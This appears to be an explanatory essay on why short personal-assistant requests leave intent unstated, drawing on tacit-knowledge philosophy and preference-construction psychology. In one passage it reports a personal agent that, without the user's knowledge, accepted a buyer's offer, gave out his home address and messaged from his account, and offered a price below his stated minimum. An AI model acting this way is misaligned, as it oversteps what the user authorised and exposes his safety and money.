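# Why everyday personal-assistant tasks are hard to specify, and how an assistant should infer and confirm what the user wants

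## What a short request leaves unsaid

A personal assistant is a person or program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as arranging meetings, booking tables, sorting mail and buying things. Secretaries used to do most of this work for the few people who could afford one. In 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI released software that does much of it for ordinary phone users. People hand over such tasks in a few words, and they often dislike a result that fits every word they said. This happens partly because users cannot always say what they want, and partly because an assistant must either guess or interrupt someone who delegated the task to stop thinking about it.

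An assistant asked to "set up lunch with Dana next week" has to decide at least ten things the user did not mention, though few people would call the seven-word request unclear.

| Open detail | Constraint or preference? | Inferable or ask-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Constraint where the calendar is full, preference among the free days | Inferable from the calendar, on the user's side |
| Hour | Preference, within whatever counts as lunchtime | Inferable from earlier lunches |
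| Length | Constraint if something follows, otherwise preference | Inferable, unless this lunch is unlike the others |
| Place | Constraint on what Dana can eat, preference for the rest | Partly inferable from earlier bookings |
| Who travels | Preference, or a constraint if Dana is an important client | Ask-only, unless the two have a habit |
| Who pays | Constraint, since it caps the price | Ask-only |
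| Which existing events may move | Constraint | Mostly ask-only |
| Tone of the invitation | Preference | Inferable from earlier mail to Dana |
| How soon to send it | Preference | Ask-only |
| What the calendar entry reveals | Constraint if colleagues can read the calendar | Ask-only |

A constraint rules options out, while a preference ranks the options that remain. If Dana cannot eat gluten, the assistant has to exclude some restaurants, but if the user likes quiet rooms, it only has to reorder the list. Missing a preference makes the lunch slightly worse, whereas breaking a constraint may mean the lunch can't happen. People use the same words for both, so "not too far" can mean a ten-minute limit before a board meeting or a mild dislike of walking.

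*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI systems that research a question and write up the answer, sorts the contents of a query in a similar way. It separates preferences (format, depth, audience, the criteria for a good answer) from proper names and from limits of scope, such as a period or a location. Under this scheme, the lunch request contains one name ("Dana"), one limit of scope ("next week") and no preferences.

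The terms in the right-hand column come from *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a phone. (An agent, here and below, is an AI system that acts in software by itself.) A detail is inferable if the user's past behaviour or known facts can settle it, and ask-only if no record settles it, so that only the user can supply it. For each task, the benchmark collects the user-dependent details that the instruction leaves open. It gives each detail an intended value and exactly one source, either the user's activity history or the user. Habits and stable facts leave traces in the history, but present circumstances do not.

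An agent is easy to score when each detail has exactly one source, but real lunches are less clear-cut. Suppose the user has had four lunches with Dana. Three lasted an hour, and one, in the week Dana lost her job, lasted two and a half. In most weeks the assistant can infer the length from this history, but the history doesn't show whether next week will be an exception, and if it is, the assistant has to ask. It is similarly hard to infer which events can be moved, because a dentist's appointment and a casual catch-up look much alike on a calendar, and only the user knows which of them took two months to get.

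The ten details are also related, since the purpose of the lunch, which the request leaves unstated, changes half of them. If Dana is an old friend, an assistant can fill in most of the table from the user's habits, and a mistake would do little harm. If Dana is a recruiter for a competitor, the restaurant should be well away from the office, Dana probably pays, and putting "Lunch with Dana (recruiter)" on a shared calendar would be a serious mistake.

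Users seldom think to mention that fact, because to them it is the most obvious thing about the lunch. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that omissions from a request are not random, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even where an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. Telling users to be more careful is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because they tend not to notice what they have left out.

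### Intent, specification and stakes

*Intent* is the outcome the user would endorse on seeing it, including whatever they left out of the request. This definition relies on the user's later judgment rather than their thoughts while typing, since they may not have considered how long the lunch should last. More than one outcome can qualify. The user might accept either Thai food on Tuesday or Italian on Thursday, in which case the assistant can arrange either one.

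The *specification* is all the information the assistant can use to work out what counts as a good result. It includes the request, the calendar, old mail, permission settings and standing preferences, which apply across many occasions, such as no meetings before ten. A request is *underspecified* if it leaves open details that matter to the user. The seven-word request about Dana is underspecified no matter who receives it. A secretary who has worked for the user for ten years still has a nearly complete specification, while a program installed this morning has only the request. If the program has no access to the calendar, it has to ask even which day the lunch is.

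*Mis-specification* is a mismatch between the outcome the assistant aims at and the user's intent. An assistant can avoid it when a request is underspecified by guessing well or asking, but it can occur even when an instruction is perfectly clear. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which examines how agents handle requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of a user who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. The user may well want emergency contacts to get through. An assistant that simply silences the phone has followed the instruction literally, and the paper classes its reading as incomplete rather than wrong.

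*Stakes* are how much is lost if a task is done wrongly, given how hard the mistake is to undo. They vary a good deal even among the tasks involved in arranging one lunch. If the restaurant charges no cancellation fee, a wrong booking takes only a minute to undo. But an assistant can't take back a stiff invitation once an old friend has read it, or a calendar entry once colleagues have seen it.

### What people hand over in late 2026

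Software can now do most of the work of arranging Dana's lunch. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* that Google's AI search became able in July to add events to a calendar and take the user's schedule into account. By August, ChatGPT could find open restaurant tables, book them and join a waitlist, according to Komando (2026) in *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*.

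Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. Ortutay says its uses include sending email, booking travel, filling in forms and negotiating for the user (*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Albergotti compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command (*Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, 2026).

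OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", always-on agents that can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as taking on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. In another example, a dot notices that the price of a television the user bought has dropped, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

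Google's version can use the telephone. It grew out of a feature that Google introduced for paying subscribers in May, according to Steele (2026) in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*. Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* on 17 November that it was now free in six countries. It can draw on the user's email, calendar, passwords and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Users can set a hard spending cap, and the system should ask for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Woodward concedes that testing has not eliminated all mistakes.

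In the demonstration, Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service appointment for the family's 2019 Honda Odyssey. Gemini called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and added it to the calendar, all in under five minutes. But the request specified the day, the part of the day, the vehicle, the job and the businesses to call, so Gemini had to guess very little that mattered. Woodward's request for a USB-C charger left more open, and Gemini asked about wattage and colour. Wattage is close to a constraint, since a weak charger will not run a laptop, and anyone who knows which laptop it is for can infer it. Colour is a preference, and for most people an assistant can learn it only by asking.

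Satisfied users also tend to describe errands with one clearly right outcome, such as a refund that either arrives or doesn't. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* quotes Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco who lets an agent handle returns of online purchases. Roszak got $250 back, and saved about 40 minutes when the agent booked an appointment with the electric company.

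Lunch is harder. In October, the Korean reporter 서 (Seo, 2026) gave a dot a request similar to the Dana one. In *"점심 약속 언제 잡을까" 물었더니…먼저 챙기는 AI 비서 '닷츠'*, Seo asked which days next week were free for a lunch appointment. The dot read the calendar, listed the open lunch slots, and asked whether it should also check where the events before and after each slot would take place, to allow for travel. This was good work, because the question did not mention travel time and an empty calendar slot does not show it. But the dot had only the easier part of the job, since Seo asked just for a list of days and it did not have to choose a restaurant or write to anybody.

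An assistant's actions also affect other people. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated reservation requests, just as Meta brings Muse to the country.

### Botched jobs and wrong aims

An assistant can disappoint a user because it can't do the task, or because it does the task well but pursues the wrong goal. The complaints from autumn 2026 include both kinds of failure.

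Matt Smith, an investor, gave an agent a photo of a shopping list, and 72 eggs arrived at the house. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) recounts the exchange that followed. The agent had put four cartons of eighteen eggs in the cart and could find no note explaining why. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but the list had no such line. The list showed what Smith wanted, and the agent failed to follow it.

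*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, given out his home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

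Muse handled the sale competently. It found a buyer, closed the deal and got the buyer to the door. It also had permission to share the address, because Robb had clicked "always allow" when first connecting Muse to a Marketplace profile that contained a pickup address. But Robb had assumed that Muse would check before accepting an offer or sharing that information. This assumption was not part of the specification, so the aim Muse pursued differed from Robb's intent. That is mis-specification, and the stakes were higher than the sale of a keyboard would suggest, because an address can't be made private again once a stranger has it.

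Robb's second complaint, like the egg example, is about an agent breaking a constraint the user had stated. On another item, Muse seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum already set. Meta acknowledged the error.

A rough way to separate these cases is to ask whether one more sentence from the user would have prevented the mistake. "Check with me before you agree to anything" might well have spared Robb the night-time visit. An extra sentence would not have prevented the mistake with the eggs, and Robb had already stated the minimum price. The test is rough because guessing what people want is itself a skill. A thoughtful human seller would have known without being told that Robb wanted to hear about a stranger's visit beforehand. Still, the two kinds of failure need different fixes. If the assistant had been better at closing sales, the stranger would have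 arrived at Robb's door sooner. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* observes that a task can be ill-posed even when the assistant can carry out every plausible reading of it.

### Three ways of being an expert

The claim that everyday tasks, at which everyone is an expert, expose more mis-specification than technical ones is somewhat plausible but poorly supported. Robb needed no training to see that something had gone wrong, but two anecdotes that spread through social media don't show how often such failures happen. Two words in the claim are also imprecise.

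"Expose" could mean that more mismatches occur in everyday tasks, or that people notice more of those that occur. Someone who asks an agent to set up a home network may get one that favours convenience over security, and may never find out. That mismatch is as real as Robb's. It is much easier to believe that people notice more mismatches in everyday tasks than that more occur, and the two claims need separate evidence.

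"Expert" is worse, because it covers three abilities that people often have separately: doing the task, judging the result, and saying in advance what they want. A person who commissions a portrait can judge it without being able to paint. A taxpayer can say in advance that they want the lowest lawful bill and no trouble with the authorities, but may be unable to prepare the return or tell whether the accountant has achieved this. Nearly everyone can arrange a lunch and see at a glance that the restaurant is wrong, but if asked beforehand for a full list of requirements, they will name four or five and omit the one they are later annoyed to find unmet.

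The claim holds only if people are good at doing everyday tasks and judging the results, but bad at saying in advance what they want. Someone who has arranged hundreds of lunches has settled the ten details many times, so they have an established way of doing things that the assistant can miss, and the miss can't be blamed on the user's ignorance of the task. They notice it because they are good at judging the result. If "everyone is an expert" also meant that users could say in advance everything they wanted, it would be an argument against the claim, because users could simply write it all down and everyday tasks would be among the best specified.

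People may fail to say what they want for different reasons. Some know what they want but did not think it worth typing, and would answer if asked. Some have tacit knowledge, which shows in what they do and judge but which they have not stated or cannot state. Others have no preference yet and will form one when they see the options. A clarifying question asked before the assistant acts reliably helps only the people who already have an answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) objects that earlier work on agents and underspecified requests still assumes a user who can supply any preference when asked. *iPrefBench* makes a similar assumption by giving every open detail an intended value. If that assumption is wrong, asking may not settle some of the "ask-only" details in Dana's lunch, because the user does not have the answer either.

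## Why people cannot state the rules they follow

Most people who can arrange a good lunch could not write instructions for arranging one. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this was normal for skilled people. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and argued that a skill is not a stock of facts or rules that a person consults.

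Ryle attacked the view, which he nicknamed "the intellectualist legend", that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef silently recites the recipe and then cooks. If this were right, a user who delegates a lunch would already have the rules for a good lunch in words, and an assistant could just ask for them.

People can act intelligently without first considering a rule. Witty people can't explain how they make their jokes, and many people are tactful although nobody has written down the rules of tact. Ryle puts more weight on a regress. If an act were intelligent only when the person first considered a suitable rule, they would have to pick that rule from the thousands they know. People can pick rules intelligently or stupidly, so to pick intelligently they would first have to consider how to pick, and before that how to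 consider picking, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin to act. Since people do act intelligently, some of their intelligent acts have no considered rule behind them.

A person who has a good rule must still know how to apply it. Ryle notes that a maxim is general and can't fit every detail of the case at hand, so a soldier does not become a shrewd commander just by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy. Likewise, a user can tell an assistant to "choose somewhere suitable for a client", but the assistant can follow that rule only if it can already tell which restaurants are suitable.

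Ryle's example of a boy learning chess comes closest to the position of someone who asks an assistant to arrange a lunch. The boy may learn the rules by heart and, after playing for a while, become unable to recite them. Or he may never hear them, and learn by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they reject. Either way, he knows how to play if he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. In the same way, users who complain about an assistant can recognize a mistake without ever having stated the rule it breaks.

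Epistemologists have debated Ryle's distinction for the past twenty years, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of their work misappropriates it. An assistant doesn't need to resolve that dispute, only to know whether the user can state the rule when asked. Ryle's argument doesn't answer that question. It shows that people can act well without stating a rule, but they might still be able to state one if asked, as Aristotle did when he wrote out rules of reasoning.

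### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who had turned to philosophy, starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains this by how attention works. People attend to one thing by relying on many others, as a cyclist attends to the road while relying on small movements of the hands and hips. According to Polanyi, people can say what they are attending to, but they are uncertain or entirely ignorant about what they are relying on. Looking harder doesn't help, because a detail loses its meaning once a person attends to it alone.

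Someone writing to an old friend thinks about the friend and the news. If an assistant asks why the note began "Hi D" rather than "Dear Dana", the writer has to stop and guess.

*The Tacit Dimension* also describes a way to get at knowledge that people cannot put into words. People can pick a familiar face out of thousands without being able to say how they do it. The police therefore gave witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the witnesses picked out the ones that matched. They only had to recognise the features, which is much easier than describing them. An assistant uses the same method when it shows a user three restaurants instead of asking what sort of place they want.

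### What stops people from telling

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists learn to build lasers, asked what the word "cannot" means in claims like Polanyi's. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, points out that in the dictionary "tacit" means unspoken, whereas Polanyi used it for what people are unable to say. The most famous example, riding a bicycle, fits Polanyi's usage badly, because Polanyi himself wrote down a rule for staying upright. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α should steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v:

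r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist has to turn more sharply the further the bicycle tips, and less sharply the faster it is moving. Nobody can ride by calculating each turn, because they would fall before they finished the calculation. But Collins remarks that on a small asteroid, where things fall very slowly, a cyclist could follow written instructions as if assembling flat-pack furniture. So this knowledge stays tacit on Earth because people can't react quickly enough to ride by following instructions.

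Collins therefore sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. *Relational tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they happen to relate to one another. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". *Somatic tacit knowledge* is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. *Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge. Riding through traffic also takes collective knowledge, since a rider has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the conventions differ between Amsterdam and Delhi.

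Relational knowledge is a mixed category that includes trade secrets and anything that would take too long to write out. The kind that matters most for a lunch request is what Collins calls *mismatched saliences*, where the speaker wrongly assumes that the listener knows some small, essential fact, such as that Dana is a recruiter. The speaker can't solve this by telling the listener everything, because the list would never end. They have to guess what the listener already knows, and they can guess wrong however hard they try.

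Sometimes the person who knows how to do something doesn't know which part of it matters. Bob Harrison, a scientist whom Collins watched building a laser, knew that certain wires had to be "short". He made them short by ordinary standards, and the laser would not work. Getting them short enough took a strong steel frame with heavy capacitors mounted upside down in it. Theory later explained the requirement and set a limit of eight inches. Laser builders had not mentioned a limit because for a long time they did not know there was one. Similarly, a user who has always enjoyed lunch at a certain restaurant may not know that they enjoy it because the tables are far apart.

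The ten open details of the lunch with Dana fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | What stops the user from saying it | Details of the lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | It did not occur to the user, or it would take too long to write out | Day, hour, length, most of the choice of place, which events may move, what the calendar entry should hide |
| Collective | The user absorbed it from other people and applies it case by case | Who travels, who pays, tone of the invitation, how soon to send it |
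| Somatic | It lies in the user's body | How much noise or walking the user can stand, which affects the choice of place |

The somatic entry fits poorly, since Collins had bodily skills in mind and tolerating noise is hardly a skill. The other boundaries are also unclear, because Collins insists that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to someone trying to learn them. An appointment that took two months to get is hard to move for a relational reason, and the user could explain it in one sentence. Whether the user may move a meeting their boss called depends on status, which would take much longer to explain fully.

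A user can easily write down that the person who issues the invitation pays, but the rule is different if Dana is recruiting, is much more junior, paid last time, or has just lost her job and would find the gesture embarrassing. The user handles such cases without effort but could not list them. Collins describes at length how people drive in Italy and in China, then warns that nobody could drive in either country by following the description.

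In 2010, Collins could not imagine how to invent a machine with this kind of social judgment. Language models have since made part of that view outdated. They learn from a huge amount of text written by people with manners, and can write an acceptable invitation in almost any tone. They can also easily read the scrambled sentences that Collins used to illustrate a distinctively human ability. But public text contains little about the customs of a particular office or friendship. A model can write a typical refusal of a client's invitation but lack the information that nobody at this firm refuses this client.

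### Why spelling things out does not finish the job

A determined user might try to write everything down anyway. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes a similar exercise, in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to report an ordinary conversation at home, writing what the speakers said on the left of the page and what they understood each other to mean on the right.

One student had told his wife that their son had managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. On the right-hand side, he explained that he had been bringing the four-year-old home from nursery school, that they had parked in a metered zone, and that the boy could now reach the slot, though he had always needed lifting before. His wife had understood all this at once. She inferred that they must have stopped somewhere, and asked whether they had been to the record store.

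Garfinkel then pressed the students to make the right-hand column more accurate, clear and complete, which grew harder because every explanation contained new phrases that also needed explaining. When he finally told them to assume that he knew only what they had literally written, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. A later printing of the chapter, *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities* (Garfinkel, 1972), repeats the argument that everyday life rests on countless background expectancies, which people notice only when something disturbs them.

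Garfinkel extended the point to rules and agreements, which carry an unspoken "et cetera". People who make an agreement take it to cover circumstances they did not foresee, and when one arises, they work out what the agreement meant all along. Standing preferences are similar. A user who has told an assistant "no meetings before ten" would be furious to learn that it had turned down a surgeon's only available slot, at half past nine. The user never stated this exception but would say it was obviously part of the rule.

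Garfinkel's exercise does not show that an assistant's task is hopeless. It was a classroom demonstration that demanded a literal completeness no ordinary listener asks for. An assistant needs only the few entries in the right-hand column that would change the booking, although neither the assistant nor the user can always tell in advance which ones.

### Overrating what one has said

Experiments on conversation suggest that users tend not to know how much they have left out, so they can't warn the assistant. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, gave speakers ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun" and told them which meaning to convey. The speakers said each sentence aloud to a listener and then guessed which meaning the listener had understood. They believed they had succeeded 72% of the time, but they had succeeded only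 61% of the time.

People overestimate how clearly they convey tone, and more so when they type than when they speak. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley and colleagues had students send each other sarcastic or serious statements, some by email and some by voice. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time in both cases. The partners recognised it 73% of the time by voice and 56% by email, when guessing would have given 50%. Kruger and colleagues suggest that senders "hear" the intended tone as they reread their own words, and find it hard to imagine the message without it.

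Both experiments concern ambiguity and tone, whereas "set up lunch with Dana next week" mostly leaves out facts. The audiences were also strangers or fellow students, and people may expect more of a secretary and less of a program. The mechanism should still apply to such requests. A user who knows that Dana is a recruiter reads that knowledge into the request and thinks it is complete.

### Giving the wrong reasons

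An assistant should be cautious about turning users' explanations of their past choices into rules. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people also readily explain mental processes they cannot observe, which is why the title inverts Polanyi's phrase.

In the best-known of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

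This result is a weak basis for general conclusions. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice to report, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take the result to show that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

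In a second study, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean–moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Those reasons may have been partly true, since an increase from 10% to 20% suggests that the word pairs were hardly the whole cause.

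Nisbett's study with Bellows is the most useful here. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and rated the applicant on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then compared each fact's actual effect on the ratings with the effect the readers thought it had.

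| Rating | Correlation between reported and actual effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| How much the reader liked the applicant | −0.31 |

People who never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would influence them were about as accurate as the readers on intelligence and about as inaccurate on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson infer that the readers were applying common theories about what influences a judgment rather than observing their own minds, and that the common theory about intelligence happens to be right. Critics have attacked the statistics, and a reanalysis of this study found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they deliberately looked for situations where people would be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong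 in ordinary life.

Even sceptics such as Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own plans, feelings and evaluations better than observers do. An assistant can therefore trust a user's answers to "Did you enjoy it?" and "Is this a business lunch?", but it should be warier of the answer to "What did you like about the place?" If a user credits the food when they actually liked the quiet, the assistant will keep suggesting restaurants with good food, even noisy ones.

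### Is it routine that makes people inarticulate?

These findings may explain the claim that everyday tasks expose more misread intent than technical ones. With practice, people lose the ability to state the rules they follow, as Ryle's chess player did. People have had more practice at arranging lunches than at almost anything technical, so they should find the rules they follow for lunches harder to state.

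Technical experts also have plenty of tacit knowledge. In one of Collins's laboratory examples, a Glasgow group was trying to reproduce Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals. The Glasgow scientists hung the crystal from steel piano wire, while the Russians used very fine Chinese silk thread. Tungsten wire worked even better, but only if someone had polished it to just the right degree, which nobody could describe. The Glasgow group understood how much these details mattered only after working with one of the Russians. If practice makes experts unable to explain what they do, it does so in physics as well as in everyday tasks, and programmers also have habits they have never written down.

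People may be able to state the rules for some tasks but not others because of how they learned them. Nisbett and Wilson looked for cases in which people could report accurately on their own judgments, and found the best evidence among clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. They expect the same of car mechanics deciding whether a fault lies in the ignition or the carburettor. These people were told which signs to look for and how much weight to give each, so they can repeat what they were taught. Even so, every study that compared the weights people reported with the weights they used found serious discrepancies. Hardly anyone has been formally taught how to arrange lunch. Most people learned by watching others and noticing when someone objected, so they never heard the rules stated. If this explanation is right, how much someone has practised a task matters less than whether anyone ever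 put the rules into words for them.

A second difficulty is that most of the lunch details are relational knowledge, which a user may be unable to list but can supply in answer to a good question. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who could not list where everything is but goes straight to the right shelf when shown a broken part. Asking a user "What are your requirements for lunch?" will get a poor answer. The assistant will probably get a good one if it asks, "The quiet place is twenty minutes away; is that too far on Tuesday?"

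Asking people what they mean has limits, however. Garfinkel's students also tried asking acquaintances to explain ordinary remarks. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, a member of her car pool asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then replied with hostility that a flat tyre was a flat tyre and that the question was crazy. People expect a listener to share most of the background, and they resent one who doesn't. An assistant therefore needs to know a fair amount about the user before it can ask a question that the user will find sensible.

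Watching avoids this problem. Collins quotes an account of Japanese potters whose apprentices learn almost without instruction. An apprentice who dares to ask a question may be told that the answer would have been obvious to anyone watching the potter work. But an assistant that learns from old bookings has less information than an apprentice, because a booking records the restaurant the user chose but not the four the user rejected.

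Ryle also distinguishes habits from skills. A person acting from habit repeats what they did before, whereas a skilled person keeps adjusting. Booking the same table for lunch every Friday is a habit, and an assistant can copy it from the calendar. Deciding where to take a friend who has just lost a job takes judgment, and the user may choose well by departing from all earlier lunches.

The original claim is partly right, because people can't state all of their rules beforehand, though they can state almost any one of them when somebody raises the right case. They also overestimate how much an assistant has understood. Collins similarly argues that people can make any particular piece of their relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once. These limits are enough to explain why a user who has been eating lunch for decades still sends a seven-word lunch request and then dislikes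 the result. They don't show that everyday requests go wrong more often than technical ones, because none of these researchers compared the two.

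## Preferences that form only when options are seen

Suppose the assistant arranging lunch with Dana asks whether the user would mind sharing a table with strangers. One user has hated shared tables for years but forgot to say so. Another has never thought about it, pictures the scene and decides against it. Both say they would mind, and the assistant records the same preference for each. But the second user had no such preference until the assistant asked. A preference that a person forms while making a choice, rather than beforehand, is called a *constructed preference*.

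A preference that a user forms on the spot may depend on how the question is worded, which other options are shown, or whether the assistant asks for a choice or a price, whereas an existing preference should not. Theories of rational choice assume that the method of asking makes no difference, an assumption psychologists call *procedure invariance*. Gambling experiments gave early evidence that it is false.

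### One student and two bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose one bet from each of several pairs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A transcript lists the answers of one student, who judged everything three times for points that the experimenters later converted into money.

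| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 400 points, with a chance of 35 in 36 | 1,600 points, with a chance of 11 in 36 |
| Lose | 100 points, with a chance of 1 in 36 | 150 points, with a chance of 25 in 36 |
| Average value | 386 points | 385 points |
| Times chosen | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest selling prices | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

A bet's average value is what it would pay per play over many plays. For the safe bet, this is (35/36 × 400) − (1/36 × 100), or about 386. The two bets are almost equally good on average, so either preference would be reasonable. But this student preferred the safe bet when choosing between them and the long shot when setting a price for each.

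An experimenter could make money from these answers. She sells the student the long shot for 550 points, the last price he named. She then offers to swap it for the safe bet, which he says he would rather play, and buys the safe bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points, owns neither bet and, by his own answers, should be willing to start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students who had played for real stakes. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after the experimenter explained this "money pump". The other two refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt.

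These reversals were common. In a larger experiment with imaginary stakes, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Carelessness would have produced both kinds about equally often. The students weren't indifferent either, since they had felt as strongly about the choices they reversed as about the others.

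Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who set a price start from the amount they could win and then reduce it too little to allow for the risk. Someone who starts at 400 points has little to subtract, whereas someone who starts at 1,600 has to subtract about 1,200 and stops too soon. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they compare the bets directly and pay more attention to the odds. One student explained that the long shot's value changed when it "wasn't being compared with something".

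In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) recounts how economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and designed new experiments to remove those flaws, but the reversals persisted. Other economists finally eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

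An assistant has little reason to ask anyone to price a gamble, and the effect is weaker when the prizes are not money. When Slovic and two colleagues offered bets on prizes such as a dinner for two, the rate of reversals was 24%, against 41% for money. But people also give conflicting answers when asked about their preferences in other ways. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic attributes the difference to people relying more on the most important attribute when they choose than when they work out an exact trade-off.

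A user might therefore give inconsistent answers to "How many extra minutes would you travel for a quieter restaurant?" and "Would you like the quiet place twenty minutes away or the noisy one next door?" Neither answer is clearly the user's true preference. Similarly, when Slovic and his colleagues say that students "overpriced" the long shot, they don't mean that the students' choices revealed what they really wanted.

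Psychologists and consumer researchers concluded that people often have no stored ranking to report. *Beyond expert users*, which criticised assistants for assuming that users can answer any question, builds on two works from this research. One is a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose title includes a question about people's values, "Is There Anything in There?" In the other, *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), Bettman, Luce and Payne argue that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because people can process only so much information, so they construct preferences using strategies that vary with the task.

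This is a problem for defining intent as the outcome the user would endorse on seeing it, because which restaurant the user endorses may depend on the alternatives the assistant shows alongside it. Slovic describes a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about informed consent in medicine. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the treatments, the doctor helps create the preferences that are supposed to guide the decision. MacLean concludes that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that picks three restaurants out of three hundred has a similar influence, though over a much less important decision.

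### Questions, examples and explanations

*Beyond expert users*, a paper by three Stanford researchers, turns the idea of constructed preference into a model for testing assistants. Its example is a person buying hiking boots for the first time. The buyer can state a size and a budget but may not know that some boots run narrow, or that tread depth determines which ground is safe to walk on. Asking a buyer who has never heard of tread depth to choose one will not help.

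The model represents a user by a *preference state*, the set of features on which the user has formed a preference so far. If Sₜ is the preference state at turn t of the conversation, then

S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₃ ⊆ …

so the set can grow but never shrink. It starts nearly empty, and what the assistant says determines what enters it. The researchers borrow three kinds of feature from economics, where they describe what a buyer needs in order to judge a product:

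- *Search features*, such as price and size, need only a question, because the user can answer at once.
- *Experience features* need examples, because the user knows what they like only when they see it.
- *Credence features* need an explanation, because the user lacks the knowledge to have a view. Few shoppers can choose between viscose and lyocell until somebody tells them how the fabrics differ.

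Examples and explanations can also bring out a search feature, but a question can't bring out the other two kinds.

In a test of these assumptions, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference for every feature without help, and 44% gave all three kinds of response. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with, and gender was the only one that everyone treated the same way.

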